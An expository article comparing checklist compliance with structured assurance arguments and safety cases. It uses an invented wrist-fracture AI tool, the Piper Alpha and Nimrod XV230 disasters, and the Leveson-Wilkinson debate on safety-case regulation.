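# Assurance arguments and checklist compliance for AI systems: intended use, exclusions and behaviour outside operating conditions

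## What a checklist shows and what an assurance argument shows

Safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long had to do this, and developers of AI systems increasingly have to as well. One way is checklist compliance, in which the developer claims that the system is acceptable because each item on a prescribed list is complete. The list often contains an acceptance criterion, a threshold set in advance that the system must reach for approval, such as 95% on a test. The other way is to write an assurance argument, which lays out the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe for a particular job.

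The formal definition comes from the 15026 series of standards, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly with the engineers' association IEEE. The part on vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance argument as an artefact that "links tangible evidence and assumptions" to provide "a convincing and valid argument" of a claim in a given context. "Valid" is meant in the logical sense, that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The argument in an assurance case must also be sound, which means that its premises are true as well. Valid reasoning from a false test result could therefore count as an assurance argument but fail as an assurance case.

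A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It contains the argument together with its evidence, for a stated system, use and environment.

Whether the developer uses a checklist or an assurance argument, anyone who relies on the system needs to know what it is for, what it is not for, and what it does when circumstances change. The intended use is the task, users and setting for which the developer offers the system (the term in EU law is "intended purpose"). An exclusion is a use, user group, input or behaviour that the developer rules out. Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the developer's claims about the system hold. Engineers of automated vehicles call theirs the operational design domain (ODD), which includes the road types, weather and speeds for which they design the driving system.

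A system's fallback response is what it does when its operating conditions no longer hold, such as stopping, refusing, or handing over to a person. The right choice depends on the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, points out that an immediate stop may suit a stationary robot arm but be dangerous for a balancing robot or one holding something hot. According to the survey, broad labels such as "indoor operation" are also poor descriptions of operating conditions because they omit details that change the risk, like the robot's load and how close people come to it.

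### The parts of an argument

An assurance argument starts from a claim, a statement that is either true or false. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, a full claim names a property of the system, the limits within which its value must lie, how much uncertainty is tolerable, how long the claim applies and under what conditions. Most everyday statements include less than this, and "The tool is accurate" includes almost none of it.

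A reasoning step connects a claim to the smaller claims that support it. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering give a simple example in an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardization. A product is safe if, among other things, its maker has the electrical hazard under control. That requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. Each premise becomes a claim that needs its own support, until evidence can support one directly.

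The steps in that chain may hold only if certain assumptions are true, for instance that the user has experience or that the current stays below a certain level. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without proving it. Context, by contrast, defines what the words mean and how widely the claim applies. For example, it might define "adult" as anyone aged 18 or over.

Evidence is the data at the bottom of an assurance argument, such as test results, inspections or design documents. The part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) on assurance cases defines an item of evidence as the document together with the scope within which the evidence applies, its uncertainty (including how credible the source is) and the assumptions behind it. A test report that doesn't record whom the developer tested is incomplete by this definition.

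A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that the drone may meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The developer can measure wind at altitude, restrict the drone to low flight, or find grounds for thinking the doubt is mistaken. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) follows Assurance 2.0, one of the stricter methods. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it applies to unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The safety case is not complete until its author refutes the doubt or openly accepts that it remains.

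Engineers usually draw an assurance argument as a diagram, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) names two common notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, has six: goals (its word for claims), strategies (reasoning steps), solutions (references to evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context. GSN forbids loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself. A context at the top of the diagram also applies to everything below it, so an author who writes "adults only" there cannot quietly rely on a different population further down.

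The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true, so a neat diagram can still be wrong. According to the standard, the notation is valuable because it lets other people follow the reasoning and challenge it.

### An invented example: a tool that finds wrist fractures

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company sells software that looks for wrist fractures in X-rays. To be approved, the software must detect 95% of them. The company collects 2,000 X-rays that each show a fracture, 1,900 from adults and 100 from children, and runs version 2.3 of the software on them. Here is the completed checklist.

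| Item | Result | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2,000 test X-rays with a fracture | 2,000 | Yes |
| Two radiologists confirmed every fracture | Signed record on file | Yes |
| Tool detects at least 95% of fractures | 1,905 of 2,000 (95.25%) | Yes |
| Manual describes the intended use | "Finds wrist fractures in X-rays" | Yes |
| Team completed a cybersecurity review | Report on file | Yes |

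The checklist has been filled in truthfully, and the tool passes. But the 1,905 fractures it found consist of 1,835 out of 1,900 in adults (96.6%) and 70 out of 100 in children (70%). Children supplied 5% of the test images but 30 of the 95 missed fractures. The overall rate stays above 95% only because so few of the images were of children. If the rate in each group stayed the same, the overall rate would fall below 95% once children made up more than about 6% of the fractures. In a hospital where half the fractures were in children, it would be about 83%.

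So the acceptance criterion measured the tool and the mix of patients together, while the manual promises something about wrist X-rays in general.

An argument for the same tool could begin with the claim that version 2.3 is acceptably safe as an aid to emergency doctors looking for wrist fractures in adults. The context defines an adult as anyone aged 18 or over and a readable image as one that meets a written quality standard. The argument assumes that hospital records give the patient's correct age. The reasoning step divides the images the tool could receive into readable images of adults, images of children, and unreadable images. The developer argues that the tool is acceptably safe if it does well enough on readable adult images and a radiologist handles the rest. Each part of this reasoning needs its own support.

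| Statement | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The tool detects at least 95% of fractures in readable wrist X-rays of adults | The adult test (1,835 of 1,900), with a record of the version, the hospitals and the scanners |
| Exclusion | The tool gives no result for patients under 18; their images go to a radiologist | The children's test (70 of 100) as the reason for the exclusion; a trial with children's X-rays, including some with no recorded age, to count how many the tool reads anyway |
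| Behaviour outside operating conditions | The tool gives no result for an unreadable image and sends it to a radiologist | A trial with blurred, cropped and badly exposed images; hospital records showing that a radiologist reads the rejected images in time |

The company's original test supports the claim about intended use. The test is a reason to exclude children, but it is not evidence that the software rejects their X-rays, and it has no bearing on unreadable images. A sentence in the manual saying "not for children" would not settle the matter either, because a busy doctor may never read the manual. The fallback response depends on something outside the software, a radiologist to take over, who may not be available at three in the morning.

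The test results support the narrower claim about adults more firmly than the original claim. Because the test used a sample, the true rate is uncertain. For adults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95.7% to 97.3%, entirely above the pass mark. For the whole mixed set, it runs from about 94.2% to 96.1%, so the true rate may be below the pass mark even for that same mix of patients.

A sceptical reviewer would still have several objections. All 2,000 test images contain a fracture, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, and a tool that marked every wrist as broken would have scored 100%. This is a defeater for the reasoning step, since detecting fractures is only part of being a safe aid. The evidence is also open to doubt if the company decided to exclude children after seeing their results, because it may have narrowed the claim to fit the data. Testing the tool on a new sample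 of adults would check this. Doctors may also trust the tool's all-clear and stop looking for the fractures it misses, which were 65 of 1,900 in adults.

Under the Assurance 2.0 rule, the top claim therefore remains unsupported until the company tests the tool on healthy wrists and answers the other doubts. The checklist has led to approval, whereas the argument has so far only identified work still to be done. This makes the argument useful for finding gaps, though a company with a launch date may not welcome the extra work.

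Suppose the company finishes that work and then releases version 2.4. It now needs traceability, meaning recorded links from each claim to its evidence, and to the system version and conditions that the evidence covers. With those links, an engineer can see that the 1,835 detections belong to version 2.3 and work out which tests to repeat. Doubts need similar records, and Gohar and colleagues recommend noting, for every defeater, the version in which somebody found it, the operating context to which it applies and the assumptions behind it. The developer of an AI product may not control when the version changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice.

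### What lists do well

One more checklist item, "detects at least 95% of fractures in every age group", would have caught the problem with the children without a diagram or a debate about reasoning steps. A company writing an assurance argument doesn't have to look at age either. The assurance-case part of the standard sets requirements for the structure of a case but, as ISO/IEC/IEEE state in its introduction, not for the quality of its contents. A careless company could therefore produce a correctly structured argument that relies on the same 95.25%.

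A checklist and an assurance argument differ mainly in when someone has to think of patient age. Whoever writes a checklist must think of it beforehand, for every product the list will ever cover. An argument provides another chance to notice it, because the claim has to say which patients the system is for and a reviewer can then ask whether the evidence matches. This depends on the reviewer knowing enough to ask. There is little good evidence on whether arguments lead to safer systems in practice.

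Checklists make approval predictable. A company knows before it spends any money what approval will take, and two inspectors with the same file should reach the same answer. Checklists are also quick to audit, since checking that a signed report exists takes minutes, while judging whether an argument holds can take an expert days. Finally, they help teams remember requirements outside their main focus. In the invented example, the cybersecurity review has nothing to do with fractures, and a team absorbed in detection rates could easily skip it if it were not on the list.

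A checklist works best when the people who write it already know what tends to go wrong. Adler and Kläs recommend assurance cases when people do not yet have enough experience with a new and possibly dangerous technology.

In practice, people freely combine checklists and assurance arguments. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from Adelard, the company that developed the notation, includes the sample claim "Unit testing is complete", which could appear on any checklist. One of its sample arguments is that wiring conforms to the relevant electrical standards. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on argument diagrams, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, accepts "process followed" as evidence but classes it as qualitative and indirect. A finished checklist can therefore serve as evidence in an argument, provided the author explains why finishing it bears on the claim it supports.

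A checklist can also require an argument, as when a regulator includes the item "the developer has supplied a safety case and an independent expert has reviewed it". It is harder to decide how much else the list should contain. Adler and Kläs argue in their KAN article that regulators should concentrate on the claims that are essential for safety, which are usually near the top of the argument. A rule about a lower-level detail may have no place in a valid argument for a particular product, in which case it needlessly restricts the design or adds expense.

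## From prescribed rules to safety cases, 1965 to 2009

Prescribed rules, such as those for steam boilers, were saving lives long before anyone wrote a safety case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, cites an 1899 assessment of the British boiler laws, which mostly set up inspections and investigations. Between 1866 and 1875 there were 561 boiler explosions, which killed 636 people. Between 1886 and 1895 there were 317, which killed 185, even though factories were running their boilers at much higher pressures. Some of the improvement came from better boiler construction, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them.

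Other rules dealt with one particular danger after it had killed people. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated underground. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two outlets. A rule like this is easy to check, but it is written after the accident. Rushby considers this the main limitation of the approach, and thinks it matters more as machines become more complex and less like their predecessors.

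Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, an operator needs a licence for its site, and the regulator can attach safety conditions to the licence. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, shortly before the Act.

Condition 23 of today's licences is typical of the approach. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must identify the conditions and limits that safety requires. One such limit might keep the pressure in a pipe low enough that the pipe will not whip around if it breaks. Condition 23 does not give the figure, so the operator has to work it out and show why staying below it is enough.

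### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Meanwhile, offshore oil companies still worked under prescribed rules. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety management changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes these as rigid regulations that applied equally to every installation and that the government enforced by inspection.

Piper Alpha was a North Sea production platform run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, one of its two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, cut out. The night shift tried to start the other pump, which was down for maintenance. They did not know that somebody had removed a safety valve from that pump's relief line, or that the plate covering the gap was not leak-tight. Condensate leaked out and exploded, cutting the main power and disabling the control room. Larger explosions and fires followed. The disaster killed 167 men, and most of the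 61 survivors escaped by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, spent 13 months on the public inquiry. Vielvoye (1990) reported the inquiry's main criticisms of Occidental in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The company already had a system for preventing this kind of mistake. Workers needed a permit for any job on the platform's equipment, so that one job would not interfere with another. But the night shift never learned of the missing valve, and Cullen found that this was not an isolated failure. Because managers heard of no problems, they had been too easily satisfied that the permit system worked.

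Piper Alpha had diesel fire pumps, but staff switched them to manual during diving operations. It also had a water deluge system, but scale would have blocked many of the outlets. An inspector with a checklist could still have ticked off the permits, the pumps and the deluge system, since the platform had all three.

Inspectors from the Department of Energy visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, shortly before the fire. They checked a sample of the platform's equipment and practices. Even allowing for the sampling, Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed deficiencies that were easy to find.

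One problem was a shortage of inspectors. In the House of Commons exchange recorded in Hansard (1990), the opposition's Frank Dobson put the number of full-time field inspectors at eight, for 217 installations. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the total number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60. He also pointed out that inspections of Piper Alpha had found some deficiencies, and that the government had successfully prosecuted Occidental over several of them. Cullen accepted that understaffing had made the inspections worse, but doubted that inspections of this type could ever effectively assess how an operator managed safety. In a few days, an inspector can check whether a fire pump is there, but it is much harder to tell whether the night shift will hear about a missing valve.

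Cullen also criticised the rules themselves because many imposed a solution when they should have set an objective, and they had fallen behind the technology. Companies might therefore put compliance ahead of safety in a wider sense, and reject a better design because the rules did not mention it.

Cullen proposed that each operator assess its own installation and present the result to the regulator as a safety case. According to Wakeham's statement in Hansard, the case would cover the company's safety management system, its controls on major hazards, and its arrangements for temporary refuge, evacuation, escape and rescue. These last arrangements are a fallback response. On Piper Alpha, many of the men had stayed in the accommodation block, and nobody had systematically tried to lead them out. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The operator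 would then update the case regularly and whenever circumstances changed significantly. It would also audit whether its staff were following the safety management system, and the regulator would review the audits.

Cullen also kept some checklist-style requirements. The report's 106 recommendations include lifeboat places for 150% of the crew and, for every worker, a smokehood that gives at least ten minutes' protection. An inspector can check lifeboat capacity by counting seats, without a structured argument.

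The government accepted all the recommendations. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The safety case regulations followed in November 1992 and came into force on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of them. Operators finished implementing the new system in November 1995, an HSE official wrote in *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*.

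### Writing the reasoning down

An operator now knew what its safety case had to cover, but it also needed a way to set out the reasoning so that an outsider could check it. Habli and colleagues credit the main work on this problem to Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, where GSN comes from, and to Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, the company that developed CAE.

Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described how people argue in practice, in law, science or everyday life. Toulmin's model has four main parts. Suppose an engineer makes the *claim* that a relief valve on a platform will open before the pressure becomes dangerous. The *grounds* are the supporting facts, such as that the valve opened correctly in 50 tests on a workshop bench. The *warrant* is the general principle that connects the facts to the claim, here that a valve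 that works on the bench will work at sea. The *backing* is the reason to trust that principle, such as years of records comparing the same valves in both places.

This argument is most likely to fail at its warrant, because sea air corrodes metal. A checklist with the item "valve passed 50 bench tests" would record the grounds but not the warrant. The people who wrote the checklist may have had a good warrant in mind, but an inspector filling in the checklist years later would have no way to tell.

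In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra match the parts of Toulmin's argument model to CAE and GSN. In CAE, evidence is the same as Toulmin's grounds, and an argument combines his warrant and its backing. In GSN, strategies roughly correspond to warrants and solutions to grounds.

Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence was unfortunate. In classical logic, anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing anything about valves. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up this separation of reasoning from subject. Rushby would prefer every reasoning step in a safety case to be strictly logical, with all the uncertainty confined to the evidence, which would make the steps easier to check. Somebody would still have to find out about the sea air, but it would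 be a premise that needs evidence rather than part of a loosely worded step.

Adelard's method also ranks types of argument. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer a deterministic argument, such as a formal proof or an exhaustive test, to a probabilistic one based on statistics. They rank both above a qualitative argument, which relies on something only indirectly connected to the property in question. They count compliance with safety standards as qualitative, but accept that following standards works well for stable, familiar technology. They also recommend a second set of claims about the quality of the case itself, including that the evidence is good enough and that the case properly describes the system's environment.

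Bishop and Bloomfield wanted engineers to develop the safety case along with the system, and in 2000 they wrote that this should "continue throughout the lifetime of the system". A case written only at the end of a project would come too late to change the design and would not cover later modifications. Kelly's work at York added patterns, which are reusable outlines for recurring arguments. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of anyone reusing them, especially between organisations.

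The Royal Air Force soon took up these methods. The safety cases for its Tornado aircraft used GSN, and staff were to maintain them with Adelard's software, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004). The report's summary concludes that the Tornado has a valid safety case because its safety management follows UK regulations and procedures. This is a qualitative argument, the weakest type in Adelard's ranking.

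### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The RAF's Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet. Nimrod XV230 entered service in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

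Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Most of the aircraft's wreckage had disappeared, so the physical causes given are only the most probable ones. The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, which allowed the crew to shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to a summary of the accident from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), this duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay next to the No. 7 fuel tank.

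Three design decisions over twenty years created the danger. According to the Review's executive summary, Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 to supply an extra air-conditioning pack, and made mid-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. On the day of the accident, fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in the bay, where the duct set it alight.

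From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, to identify and assess potentially catastrophic hazards and reduce the risk before they could cause an accident. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

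When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73, was in both groups. For many hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended "further work". Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems misleadingly implied at the 2004 handover meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The project team and QinetiQ both signed off the work, although the project team had not read the reports carefully and QinetiQ had not read any of them.

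The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", which in Haddon-Cave's view it plainly was not. There had also been a warning in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, when part of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

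According to Haddon-Cave, many people treated the work lightly because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. That assumption made looking for hazards seem like a formality. Later critics of safety cases, such as Nancy Leveson, would call this confirmation bias. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, and nobody asked QinetiQ's representatives or BAE Systems difficult questions. Human Factors 101, in *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, describes the result as a paperwork exercise where analysis was needed.

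Thirty years of flying is evidence, but the aircraft changed during that time. The refuelling equipment had been permanent only since about 1989, so roughly the first 20 years of XV230's service gave no evidence that the equipment and the duct were safe together. Traceability would have revealed this, because somebody would have had to record which version of the aircraft each year of safe flying covered. The way the aircraft were used also changed, since by 2006 the RAF had flown the ageing Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

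The Review also blames the organisation around the project. Between 1998 and 2006 the Ministry of Defence went through repeated reorganisations and cuts, and its logistics branch had a target of reducing its output costs by 20% in five years. Delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept XV230 flying past the point when it would probably have been scrapped.

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness and a culture in which staff ask questions. He advised the Ministry to write its safety cases in-house, keep them in proportion to the danger and rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The Review sums up its advice in the acronym SHAPED, which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* also sets out. A case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

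The new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case". It has a chapter on the pitfalls Haddon-Cave identified and an annex with a checklist for describing an aircraft's operating conditions.

### What Nimrod says about arguments and lists

The Review calls the Nimrod safety case a "tickbox" exercise. A safety argument can become a form to fill in when the people responsible need the document more than they need to know whether the system is safe. They then write "Tolerable" beside each hazard and sign the page. The Nimrod would have met both requirements of a regulator's checklist that called for a safety case and an independent adviser.

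A more specific checklist might have done better. An honest answer to even a simple item, such as "No hazard is open or unclassified", would have stopped the handover in 2004. But that item would not have prevented the later mistake with H73, because it would have been complete once the project team had classified the hazard as tolerable. To find the mistake, someone had to ask why a hot duct next to fuel pipes was considered tolerable, and whether the evidence supported that classification.

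Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) uses this to support the view that safety cases are crucial when people use them effectively. The Review is strong evidence that a competent examination of the bay would have found the fire risk. It is weaker evidence for safety arguments in particular, because an enforced design rule that kept hot ducts away from fuel pipes could have prevented the same fire.

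### Fallacies in three published arguments

The Nimrod team could be an unusually bad example. In 2006, the year of the accident, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in safety cases not linked to any accident. They found eight publicly available safety arguments from industry and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another concerned air traffic management across all European airspace, and the third concerned a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. For the two aviation cases, they reviewed only the main GSN diagrams.

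Two reviewers read each argument separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments pointed to real fallacies, 45 in total across the three cases.

| Fallacy | Vertical separation | Whole airspace | Opalinus Clay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
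| Red herring | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All fallacies | 29 | 14 | 2 | 45 |
| Found by both reviewers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

"Using the wrong reasons" means offering evidence that does not bear on the claim. In the vertical separation case, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Four statements were offered in support, but only one was relevant. The other three, like checklist items, reported that somebody had specified parts of the training, which does not show that the training is any good.

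The whole-airspace case contained a fallacy of composition, because it argued that the airspace was safe on the grounds that each region was. This overlooks what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Both reviewers found the waste store's case the most convincing, but even that case gave no evidence for its claim that uncertainties had been treated pessimistically.

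Both reviewers independently found only 8 of the 45 fallacy instances, or 18%. This figure understates their consistency, because one faulty step appeared 15 times in the vertical separation case, and one reviewer marked all 15 while the other marked four and then stopped. If the second reviewer had marked every one, the overlap would still have been only 19 of 45, or 42%. When both reviewers found ambiguous language in that case, they picked out entirely different passages. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more fallacies, not to measure agreement, so the overlap is only a rough guide, but it does suggest that a single reviewer can miss a great deal.

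Three hand-picked safety cases can't show how often fallacies occur in general. The two aviation cases were also preliminary. The researchers judged the form of the arguments without assessing whether the systems were safe, and a safe system can have a badly argued case.

To help other reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues adapted five existing collections into a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories, in effect a checklist for arguments. They left out wishful thinking because they thought people were unlikely to write it explicitly into a safety case, and they assumed that authors do not set out to deceive. Both choices are reasonable for someone checking a text, but because of them the list would not have helped a reviewer find the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", or the open hazards that BAE Systems kept quiet about.

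## Comparing arguments with prescriptive standards, 2010 to 2025

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, engineers in the United States debated whether the country's offshore operators should have to write safety cases, as British operators had done since the Piper Alpha inquiry. The best-known critic of safety cases was Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT who had contributed to the presidential commission's report on the spill. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, because people had been using it in different senses.

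The ambiguity caused trouble again in 2014, when members of the System Safety mailing list discussed a New York Times article, "The Next Accident Awaits". Les Chambers had written the safety case for the environmental controls of an underground railway in Asia, and could not see what was wrong with the practice. The project had employed 50 people for three years. Its railway standards prescribed the engineering process in detail and required a safety case. The document set out what the team had planned, what it had done and where the evidence was. At the end, Chambers went through the hazard log to check that the team had dealt with every hazard.

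Leveson (2014) answered that Chambers's railway document was just a final report, which everybody writes. She objected to regulation that gives a company a safety goal, lets it decide how to meet that goal, and then relies on the company's own argument that it has done so. Chambers's document was closer to a completed checklist with references.

### Confirmation bias and the people who should catch it

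Leveson's main worry is confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to notice the evidence for that conclusion and overlook the rest. In her view, a company that must follow a prescribed process avoids this problem because it is not free to choose what it tells the regulator or to ignore negative evidence.

Chambers agreed that confirmation bias was real but thought it affected every kind of regulation, because a developer always hands evidence to a regulator and a selection of true facts can still mislead. Chambers asked for a real case in which prescription had reduced the bias, and Leveson replied that she had no more time for the list. In the same *NYTimes* thread (2014), Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why confirmation bias did not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

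Leveson has a good point about evidence that a rule can specify in advance, such as separate results for each age group in the fracture example. But a prescribed process usually includes a hazard analysis, and no rule can list every hazard of a new kind of machine. Engineers still have to decide which hazards to look for, and they can be as optimistic as people who write safety cases.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil installations for HSE from 1991 to 2001, replied point by point to Leveson's paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on a regulator who challenges each case rigorously.

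Leveson's next objection is that this makes the quality of the regulator crucial. She doubts that the United States could find enough officials able to evaluate any argument a company sends, or that the government would pay for them. Wilkinson partly concedes the point, since he thinks offshore regulators in Britain and Australia have had somewhat better staff, status and salaries than their American counterparts, at least in the past. A government that cannot match this should expect less from safety cases. The study by Greenwell and colleagues suggested that even capable reviewers miss problems.

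After Leveson's paper came out, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began to call her, and she got the impression that some American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape the procedures and hazard analyses that their industries already required. Tracy White, another member of the list, replied that a proper safety case would include a rigorous hazard analysis and show compliance with good standards. Wilkinson added that safety cases had been neither cheap nor easy for North Sea operators. But both replies describe a regime with a strong regulator, and the companies Leveson had in mind were hoping for a weak one. A government can guard against this by keeping its existing rules when it introduces safety cases, much as Cullen kept fixed requirements for lifeboats and smokehoods.

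### What the accident records can show

The strongest record Leveson cites is that of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. In testimony published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she says that the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years before 1963. The Navy set up SUBSAFE that year, after the Thresher sank, and Leveson says it lost no submarines in the next 48 years. That is true of submarines certified under SUBSAFE, but the Scorpion, which was not certified, sank in 1968.

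Wilkinson doesn't dispute the record but thinks submarines are a poor comparison. The Navy runs a few classes of similar boats. Many companies run offshore drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production vessels, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. A detailed rule that suits one may be wrong for the next. Nobody can tell from the submarine record how much of the improvement came from prescription and how much from a single owner that had just lost 129 people and was determined not to lose more.

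The statistics used against safety cases are weaker. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson notes that she gives no source. The British offshore figures he refers to begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules came into force, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after the rules. An industry may also have adopted safety cases because it was already dangerous.

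Supporters have made similar comparisons. According to the New York Times article, Europe had about a third as many chemical accidents as the United States, and some on the mailing list took this as a reason to look at British regulation. Leveson replied that Britain's good occupational safety record began at least 100 years before safety cases, with measures such as the boiler laws. She called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating. Her warning is sound, and it applies equally to her own remark about offshore oil.

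The data are also limited because most workplace statistics count injuries that keep people off work, and these do not track the risk of a major explosion. A platform can have few such injuries even if its gas system is badly maintained. Explosions are so rare that it takes decades to collect enough of them for a comparison.

### Why concrete has a pass mark and software often does not

In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), Tom Maibaum, Alan Wassyng and Mark Lawford of McMaster University in Canada, with Hans Bherer, take an example from civil engineering, the Canadian standard for concrete buildings. The standard requires concrete for thin shell structures to have a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. It also specifies where to cut an imaginary plane through a footing to calculate the forces on it, and which simplifying assumptions an engineer may make.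 Two inspectors can test the same concrete and should agree on whether it passes.

A regulator that receives a safety case has no standard test for whether the argument is good enough. Maibaum and colleagues find that research on safety cases has produced very few tools for making this judgement. They also fear that every company will argue in its own way. A regulator with hundreds of one-off cases would have little chance to build expertise, and its decisions would become unpredictable.

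The McMaster group borrows the engineering historian Walter Vincenti's distinction between normal design, which relies on established methods, and radical design, where part of those methods is missing, perhaps because the technology is untried. Most engineering is normal design. The group believes that software engineers have avoided developing a culture of normal design, and that safety cases make it easier for them to keep avoiding it.

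The usual argument against prescriptive rules is that they fall behind technology, delay better designs and leave companies thinking that safety is the regulator's job. This argument goes back to the Robens committee of 1972 and to Cullen. Maibaum and colleagues are unconvinced. They say that engineers update their codes often, and that safety should come first when it conflicts with creativity. They find it odd that supporters of safety cases, in particular, appeal to innovation.

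The best objection to the group's position comes from its own slides. The concrete standard works because theory and experiments support it, but the group admits that most software standards rely on anecdote and that engineers have very few accepted measures of software quality. Until somebody does that research, a prescriptive software standard may give inspectors something consistent to check without telling them much about safety. The group likes safety cases as a way of structuring an argument, but wants regulators to prescribe much more of the contents for each type of product, including the methods of analysis. Regulators could then compare cases more easily, although they would also need to notice when a new product no longer fitted the template.

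### The unwritten argument in DO-178C

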